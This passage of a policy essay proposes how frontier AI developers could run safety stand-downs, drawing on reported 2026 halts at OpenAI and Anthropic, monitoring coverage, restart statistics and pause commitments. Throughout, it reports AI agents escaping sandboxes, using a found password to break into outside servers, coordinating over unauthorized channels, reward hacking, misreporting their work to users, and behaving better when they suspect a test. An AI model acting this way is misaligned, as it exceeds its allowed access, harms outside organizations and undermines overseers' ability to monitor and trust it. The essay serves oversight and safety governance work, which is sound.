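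OpenAI has since given outsiders more access. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations would work inside the company, with rules on conflicts of interest and settling disputes. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on the largest RL run. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The arrangement also helps OpenAI meet commitments from its accord with the White House, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

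These assessors arrived more than six weeks after training had resumed. They will study and report on OpenAI's safeguards, but they will not decide whether a run may proceed. At Los Alamos, by contrast, the riskier work could not restart without the government's approval.

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and Anthropic intends to allow as much time as METR needs. The investigation covers the incidents themselves, so it will not directly test the environments Anthropic has put back into use.

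OpenAI has also been searching its records since July, and has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. California sued the company in November, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The two figures can't be compared directly because OpenAI counted organizations and the state counted incidents. The state has also yet to prove its claims. But both numbers are far larger than the handful of incidents that set off the halts. If either is roughly right, the Hugging Face break-in was the most visible of many incidents, and OpenAI had reason to halt earlier.

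### Which of these were stand-downs

Neither company stopped all of its work. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused some aspects of training in August while smaller runs continued. Anthropic's account lists particular kinds of evaluations and RL environments that it halted. Most of these halts were therefore closer to moratoriums than to stand-downs.

| Halt | What stopped | Length | Closest type |
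|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to production RL environments | About a month | Moratorium, with a sweep |
| Anthropic, from April | Most new product features and some research | Until early summer for most teams | Stand-down of part of the company |
| OpenAI, from July | Frontier-model runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Different for each workload | Moratorium, with re-certification |
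| OpenAI, reported in August | RL on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August | Moratorium |
| Anthropic, August | Cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL | Several weeks for most RL | Moratorium, with a graded restart |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days | Stand-down of frontier research |

OpenAI's September halt comes closest to a stand-down. It covered several kinds of work at once, whether or not a given job was under suspicion, and the company examined its systems before resuming. But it applied only to the most capable models, so researchers could keep working with weaker ones. AI agents also did much of the examining, whereas in a stand-down people normally reflect on their own habits. If those agents ran on frontier models, OpenAI must have exempted some of the most dangerous activity from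 the halt to test the safeguards against it.

Anthropic's security effort, by contrast, took people off their usual jobs for months and required each team to meet a standard before returning, which freed time for safety. It paused the development of new product features. But the risk to outside systems had come from the hacking evaluations, and those continued until the summer.

A narrow halt can be the right choice for an AI developer. A workload that cannot execute code or reach the internet is unlikely to break into anything, so stopping it gains little unless its staff are needed for the review. But it is hard to know which workloads to halt. In April, Anthropic did not include outside evaluations in its halt, and in August, OpenAI trusted connections that its own agents defeated a month later.

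Proposals later in the year extended beyond single companies. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers commit to common limits on how capable their models may become until they can understand and monitor them better. He proposed measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta called for urgent progress on safety at about the same time, but does not mention him calling for a halt.

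On 30 November OpenAI made a similar call as a company. It proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits rise as safeguards improve. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, adds that OpenAI cited its September halt as proof that it would accept a competitive loss for safety. Common limits would reduce that loss, because rivals would have to stop at the same point. They would work as an industry-wide moratorium that applied even to developers that had never had an incident.

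## What a stand-down at a frontier AI developer would consist of

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have worked out the terms of their 2026 halts largely as they went along. OpenAI, for instance, defined its stricter security requirements in the weeks after it stopped work. A developer could settle the five parts of a stand-down beforehand: the trigger, the order, the scope, the work during the halt and the restart condition. Stand-downs of ships, aircraft and laboratories are a good guide to much of this, but can mislead because an AI developer does much of its work without people and can have an accident without noticing.

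### Reading the incident count

A navy can compare this year's count of aircraft crashes with last year's because no crash goes unnoticed. An AI developer finds many of its incidents by searching logs, so its count depends on how many logs it searches. Before August 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL runs and on models that staff used internally, and did not cover every job in which a model used tools. It now monitors all frontier RL runs and evaluations, along with staff use of its coding agent, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Wider monitoring like this will uncover more incidents even if the models behave no worse.

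Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent tasks a month. In January it monitors 20,000 of them and finds four serious incidents. In March it monitors 80,000 and finds 12. The count has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 0.20 to 0.15 per 1,000 monitored tasks. The lower rate doesn't show that the models have improved. Developers tend to monitor their riskiest work first, so the tasks added in March were probably safer. A fair comparison would use the same kinds of task in both months.

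AI developers have an advantage over aviation because they can run a new detector over old transcripts, provided they have kept them. This could give a developer comparable incident counts for earlier months. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face break-in with its new safeguards in place, and the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The test favored the safeguards, since their designers knew what they were looking for. The September incident is better evidence because it happened live. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

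The developer also has to consider severity alongside the count. If one model breaks into an outside company's server, thousands of other runs may share the gap it used, much as one failed part in a T-38 jet cast doubt on the rest of the fleet. Under a workable rule, the developer would therefore halt after one incident that severe, or after the rate of minor incidents rises by a set amount. As in aviation, minor incidents give a quicker statistical warning, as long as the developer divides their number by the amount of work it monitored.

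Test results can also trigger a stand-down. Naval stand-downs are a poor guide here, because a destroyer's crew does not become able to do something far more dangerous within a week, as a developer's newest model may. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how a few days of evaluations, together with expert assessments, led the company to restrict work on Astra.

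### Stopping the agents as well as the staff

A naval squadron's aircraft stay on the ground when its crews spend a day in the classroom, but an AI developer's agents can keep working while its researchers sit in a meeting. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026). This is the company's own measure, and an agent-workday may achieve more or less than a person's. Taken at face value, it means that sending every researcher to a day of safety talks would stop about a quarter of the effort and leave the rest running with fewer people watching.

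The order therefore has to reach the computing jobs. This is feasible, since OpenAI's Control Room can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the delay arises because the software that runs the models stores each permission for a short time, and OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay. The company also checks continually for models started outside the system. Those checks probably matter more than the last few seconds, because a job missing from the register would keep running through a halt, just as unregistered vials sat in freezers until people searched for them.

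The chief executive, or a named deputy if the chief executive can't be reached, should give the order. Team heads can stop their own jobs, but each has a reason to think another team's job is the dangerous one. All the risky jobs should stop at the same time, since they may share the same faulty network. The staff reviews that follow can be staggered.

The order then has to separate work that stops at once from work that continues under supervision and work that carries on as usual:

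| Workload | During the halt | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| RL in which the most capable models use tools | Stops at once | The model acts, and training reinforces whatever scores well |
| Hacking evaluations, including those by outside testers | Stops at once | The model attacks systems on purpose, with fewer safeguards |
| Staff agents that can reach the internet or sensitive company systems | Stops at once | A mistake can reach real systems |
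| Pretraining | Continues under supervision | The model only predicts text |
| Small runs that test the safeguards | Continues under supervision, fully isolated | They supply the evidence for restarting |
| Released models serving customers | Continues | Stopping them harms people outside the company |
| Security work, monitoring and incident response | Continues | The halt depends on it |

The kind of incident that triggers a stand-down can change how a workload should be treated. Pretraining poses little danger of a break-in, but it produces weights that somebody might steal, so it should be among the first things to stop after a suspected theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft.

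An AI developer's released models are like ships in mid-ocean, because other people depend on them from hour to hour. They also usually have more protection than models in testing. Anthropic runs classifiers on its public models that block prohibited hacking as it happens, and reduces them for the outside partners who measure what a model can do. If the released model itself is at fault, the developer needs a different plan. In 2023 researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed one for correcting models already in use. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) summarizes its four stages: prepare, monitor and analyze, execute, then recover and follow up. Most of the effort comes before any incident, when the developer decides which events will trigger a response and writes a playbook that gives each person a role. The developer could then limit some customers'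 access, remove one ability or withdraw the model, without switching everything off.

Exemptions will cause as much trouble at an AI developer as they did in the Navy, because many teams can plausibly describe their work as security or safety research. One person should approve every exemption and publish the list inside the company. Each exemption should lapse after a few days unless that person renews it.

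Stopping disrupts an AI developer less than it disrupts a laboratory, where samples spoil, or a flying unit, where pilots lose practice. A training run can resume from its last saved state. If it saves every hour, a sudden stop loses at most an hour's training, plus the time the chips stand idle. Staff can use the idle chips for part of the review, by replaying old transcripts or running attacks on the sandbox.

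A developer can even restore a version of the model saved before the fault began, as Anthropic did after signs of reward hacking in February. A navy has no equivalent for a ship's crew. But this works only if the developer knows when the fault began, and it does not undo anything the model did to outside systems in the meantime.

### What people would do during the halt

The laboratories' 2014 search is the best guide for a stand-down at an AI developer, because it produced a count that others could check. An AI developer has at least four things to search.

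RL environments are probably the most important thing to review. Anthropic found that defective environments contribute disproportionately to misbehavior, particularly those that a model can cheat in or cannot solve without cheating. So a reviewer has to check whether the model can score well without doing the task, and whether anyone could do the task at all. In one incident described in Anthropic's stock-market filing, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible evaluation task, found a stored password, and used it to gain administrator access to another organization's system.

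The laboratories are a weaker guide here, because two people looking at a vial will normally agree on whether it belongs in the freezer but may well disagree about whether a model could exploit a scoring rule. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so a second reviewer should check every dismissal, and neither reviewer should be the person who built the environment.

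The developer should next search its logs, covering all recent transcripts because a sample can miss an incident, as Anthropic's July scan did. It should also trace where a misbehaving model's output went, because developers use models to write training data and grade other models. OpenAI has recommended that developers be able to identify all such uses and remove their effects, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. CDC faced a similar problem in 2014, when it had to trace anthrax that one of its laboratories had passed on to others.

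Checking permissions is almost as mechanical as taking inventory of a freezer. Staff list what each agent and job can reach, compare that with what each one needs, and remove the unneeded access. The list should include shared services that staff might not think of as a way out. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI advises developers to test every service a model could reach during training, such as an internet cache, by attacking it. Anthropic is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the company intends.

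Outside testers need the same treatment, since all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in a partner's environments. Anthropic's new rules for partners make a usable checklist. Testers should keep the keys to the model outside the test environment and confirm that every challenge is solvable. Before the real runs, they should have the model try to escape, ideally from a sandbox inside another sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Testers should also write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second may be false. In the July incidents, Claude had been told it had no access when it did, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it reached were real.

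These searches miss what only staff know, such as a safeguard that everybody bypasses near a deadline. Each team therefore needs a few hours without deadlines to report concerns. OpenAI already lets any employee report possible violations of its Preparedness Framework and request a summary of the test results behind a decision. During a stand-down, everybody would also be asked which warnings they dismissed last month and why, including those who would never file a report. Somebody should record each answer, with a date and the name of a person responsible for it, so that outsiders can tell what came of it, which they could not do with the concerns CDC collected in 2014.

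The developer should also turn each incident into a test that later models must pass. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small example. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its earlier tests had not captured, and paused access. It restored limited access only after it had built new tests from those failures and begun monitoring whole sequences of actions.

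### How many clean runs are enough

A natural restart condition is a series of test runs without a violation, such as an attempt to leave the sandbox. Suppose the true chance of a violation is $p$ in each run. The chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that the result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

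$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the violation rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which means 100 violations in the next 100,000 runs:

| Clean test runs | Highest plausible rate | Violations still possible in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
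| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

An AI developer can collect this evidence much faster than a laboratory because it can run thousands of tests at once. But the rule depends on assumptions that often don't hold for AI tests.

The $3/n$ limit assumes that the monitor notices every violation. If it catches only 60% of them, the limit rises to $5/n$, and 3,000 runs with no detected violations are consistent with up to 167 violations in 100,000 runs. The monitor may well catch fewer if its warnings also feed into training, since the model may then learn to avoid it. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in RL to avoid giving models an incentive to evade monitoring.

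The rule also assumes that runs are independent. Three thousand runs that repeat the same 30 tasks 100 times each provide a lot of evidence about those tasks, but they may be little better than 30 runs as evidence about new tasks, which puts the limit near 10%. Agents can also affect one another. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 1,200 agents communicated over an unauthorized channel in July and that about 700 joined the break-in. When agents can share a way out, the chance of one violation is a poor guide to how many will follow.

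The model may also behave better in tests than in real work, so test runs should closely resemble real work, and the developer should not count runs in which the model's reasoning shows that it suspects a test.

The developer should treat clean test runs as one part of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to a given context, which for a restart is the particular workload. The developer would argue that the model rarely tries to escape, that it would probably fail if it tried, and that a person could stop it before it did serious damage. Each claim needs its own evidence. Test runs measure how often the model tries to escape, attacks on the sandbox test whether it can contain the model, and drills with planted violations test whether the monitoring works.

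Someone then has to sign off on the safety case. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommend that several senior managers review each one, and that any of them be able to veto the run. IT之家 lists the reviewers as the head of the research department or a vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. With a veto, one doubtful reviewer is enough to keep a run stopped. But all these people work for the same company and may lose out if a release is delayed. At Los Alamos in 2004, a government official also had to sign off on the riskier work.

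An AI developer could come close to this by adding an outside assessor, such as METR, with access to the evidence. The assessor could publish a short statement of what it checked and whether it agrees with restarting. If it disagreed, the board's safety committee would have to decide and give its reasons. The company could still restart over the assessor's objection, but the objection would be public.

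### An invented example

Suppose a developer uses 2,000 RL environments in which models run code. On Sunday 28 February 2027, a model in training finds a password in a shared service and logs in to another company's server. A monitor stops that run. On Monday the chief executive orders a stand-down of every job in which the most capable models use tools, and gives the head of safety until Wednesday to publish the conditions for restarting.

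| Date | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 March | An automated check goes through all 2,000 environments and flags 200. Every team meets to report concerns. |
| 3 March | The head of safety publishes the restart conditions. |
| 3–16 March | Twenty reviewers inspect the 200 flagged environments, each taking one day per environment. |
| 17–19 March | The same reviewers inspect 60 environments drawn at random from the 1,800 that the check did not flag. |
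| 22 March | The managers with a veto sign, the outside assessor publishes a statement, and training restarts. |

The length of the halt depends on how long the inspection takes. At one reviewer-day per environment, 20 reviewers can inspect 200 environments in ten working days. With 40 reviewers it would take five days, and with ten it would take 20. If the chief executive had announced a one-week halt instead, work would have resumed after Friday 5 March with 140 of the 200 environments uninspected.

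Reviewers dismiss 50 of the 200 flags as false alarms. A second group of five people checks those dismissals, spending half a day on each. That is five days' work per person, which fits within the ten days. Meanwhile, the builders of the other 150 repair them, and any that are not ready by 22 March stay out of training.

The random sample tests the automated check. If the reviewers find no flaw in 60 environments, the rule of three implies that the share of flawed ones could plausibly be as high as 5%, or about 90 of the 1,800. That may be too many, because 80 flawed environments were enough to make a model try to attack other systems in Anthropic's experiment, although here the 90 would be mixed with 1,710 sound ones. To lower the limit to 1%, the reviewers would have to inspect 300 environments and find no flaw, which would add 12 working days. The managers who sign should decide which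 limit is low enough before they see the result.

Suppose instead that three of the 60 are flawed. Then about 90 of the unflagged environments probably are too. Inspecting all 1,800 would take the 20 reviewers 90 working days, so the sensible step is to improve the automated check using the flaws already found, run it again, and extend the halt for the new flags.

The developer could also restart sooner by leaving out the 200 flagged environments. Reviewers would do the random sample first, on 3–5 March, and training on the other 1,800 could resume on 8 March if the sample and the other checks found no problems. The developer would go without a tenth of the training tasks for two more weeks, and would restart before anyone had improved the automated check. This graded restart would often be the better choice.

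Another team would attack the sandbox during the same weeks, and a third would do the 3,000 test runs and search the logs. In this example the halt ends when the environments are done, because they take longest. In a real halt, repairing the network could easily take longer.

The review takes 285 days of work, a little over one person-year. The idle chips probably cost far more, so a developer should spend heavily on reviewers to shorten the halt, which is possible only if it has trained them in advance. Anthropic's backlog of unchecked environments in the spring of 2026 suggests that qualified reviewers are scarce.

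### What developers have promised

The most explicit pause commitment is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If a model reaches the Critical level in biology and chemistry, in hacking, or in AI self-improvement, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. In May 2026, OpenAI confirmed that the framework was still the basis of its practice on the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

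Two features limit its value for a stand-down. The first is that its trigger is a model's ability, not incidents. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it has promised only to check the evidence and review the safeguards, not to halt. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, one level below Critical, and the model later attacked decoy systems in more than half of the company's tests.

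The condition for resuming is also vague. OpenAI has to have specified the safeguards, and elsewhere the framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the danger during development, but it sets no number, test or date. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model came near the Critical level. Astra arrived before the update, and the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

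OpenAI acted on the commitment, at least in part. It paused the Astra activities that fell short of its new security controls and let the rest continue. Fortune reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. Whether a partial pause satisfies a promise to halt development depends on whether the new controls met a Critical standard, and outsiders had no published standard to compare them with.

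Anthropic pledged in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The main argument for the change is that a developer may spend years unable to show whether a model is safe or dangerous. If it paused for that long, less careful rivals would carry on, and governments would be unlikely to act on such unclear evidence.

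That is a reasonable argument against an open-ended pause by one company. It is much weaker against a halt of two or three weeks that ends when the company has finished a listed set of checks. Anthropic halted work several times in 2026 without the pledge. Axios noted the reversal of roles in August, when OpenAI paused training while Anthropic held that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By the end of that month, Anthropic had disclosed pauses of its own. Two companies are too few to prove anything, but so far the wording of their pledges has been a poor guide to whether they pause.

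Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a looser promise. In an essay late in 2026 he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but said that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would know when that point had come. The objection is fair, because a promise to stop needs a defined trigger, just as a halt needs a restart condition.

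Proposals for several developers to stop together predate all of these halts. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed "coordinated pausing". A developer whose model failed tests for dangerous abilities would pause some of its research and tell the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all resume once they had adequate precautions in place. The scheme could rely on voluntary commitments, a contract, a shared auditor or a law. Alaga and Schuett saw competition law as a serious obstacle, because companies that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel.

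Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 would set a common ceiling on capability instead of relying on failed tests. According to Exame, the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's own measurements fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki thinks that unknown new abilities might appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not propose that range as the ceiling. The measure is easy to dispute, because each developer uses different data and a model can gain ability after pretraining without its perplexity score changing. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures and have developers complete agreed demonstrations before going further, for example by showing a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

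| Commitment or proposal | Trigger | What stops | What allows work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | One model reaches the Critical level | Further development of it | Safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | Safeguards fall behind a model's abilities | Development | Adequate safeguards |
| Coordinated pausing, 2023 | One model fails tests for dangerous abilities | Related research at several developers | Agreed safety thresholds |
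| Pachocki's ceiling, 2026 | Models reach a common limit | Going beyond the limit | Agreed demonstrations of better monitoring |

None of these covers the situation of July 2026, in which a model below the top danger level did serious harm because a sandbox failed. A stand-down does, and it is also easier to promise because the developer commits to a few weeks of checks rather than a stop of unknown length.

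### Objections particular to AI

The most common objection to a stand-down is that rivals would gain ground. In its filing, Anthropic warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Even under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI rigorously confirms the facts, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the other company.

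The three weeks in the example are about 6% of a year, and the developer loses less than that because some work continues. A company with a lead of several months can absorb the loss, but one that is level with its rivals, or that has to stop four times a year, will find it much harder. After OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic reduce the competitive pressure by holding back its next top models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. A company can make a conditional offer like this without a contract and withdraw it at once if others take advantage.

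A lasting answer probably needs shared rules. Anthropic says one company can slow down alone, but slowing the whole field needs government and industry to coordinate in a way that outsiders can verify. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a joint standards body for early 2027. If it published a standard condition for restarting work, a company that halted would at least know that a rival with a similar incident faced the same checks.

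Another drawback is that a stand-down halts some safety research, because research on how agents misbehave often uses the models and tools that the halt has stopped. Exempting all of it would put some of the riskiest experiments outside the review. It is better to move safety work to the secured environments first, as OpenAI did in August, and let small experiments continue there. The developer can also protect its safety researchers' time by drawing on other staff for the review, much as Anthropic drew on its product engineers in the spring.

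Staff might also hide incidents if each one could halt the company. Automatic records, especially ones nobody can edit later, make this harder than it is in a squadron, where someone has to report a dented panel. But people still decide which jobs to monitor and which warnings to dismiss, and the company as a whole can keep an incident secret. In September, Fortune reported evidence that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it.

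OpenAI's guidelines may unintentionally add to the problem. They recommend holding the managers of a training run responsible for its safety case and incident response, and including both in performance reviews. This should make managers care about safety, but a manager who expects to lose a bonus over an incident has a reason to call it a false alarm. Reviews should therefore reward managers for reporting and fixing problems quickly, and ignore the number of incidents. Anyone who dismisses a warning should also know that a second person will read it.

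The most serious objection is that a short halt cannot fix alignment. In August OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run, partly to collect more evidence that its models were aligned. At the end of September it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model was less honest with users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to build later models by running more RL on the same base model, which takes far longer than a stand-down.

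A halt can still remove some of the causes. Anthropic's experiment with the 80 flawed environments shows that bad training tasks can produce dangerous behavior, and a sweep finds such tasks. Anthropic also found that environments designed to teach good behavior can substantially reduce reward hacking, so the sweep could also check how many of those the training includes. Anthropic adds that cheating in training is not the only source of misalignment. The other sources will remain when work restarts, so the restart should depend on containment and monitoring that would hold even if the model misbehaved. If the developer cannot show that they would hold, it should keep the most capable models stopped and let the rest of the work resume.
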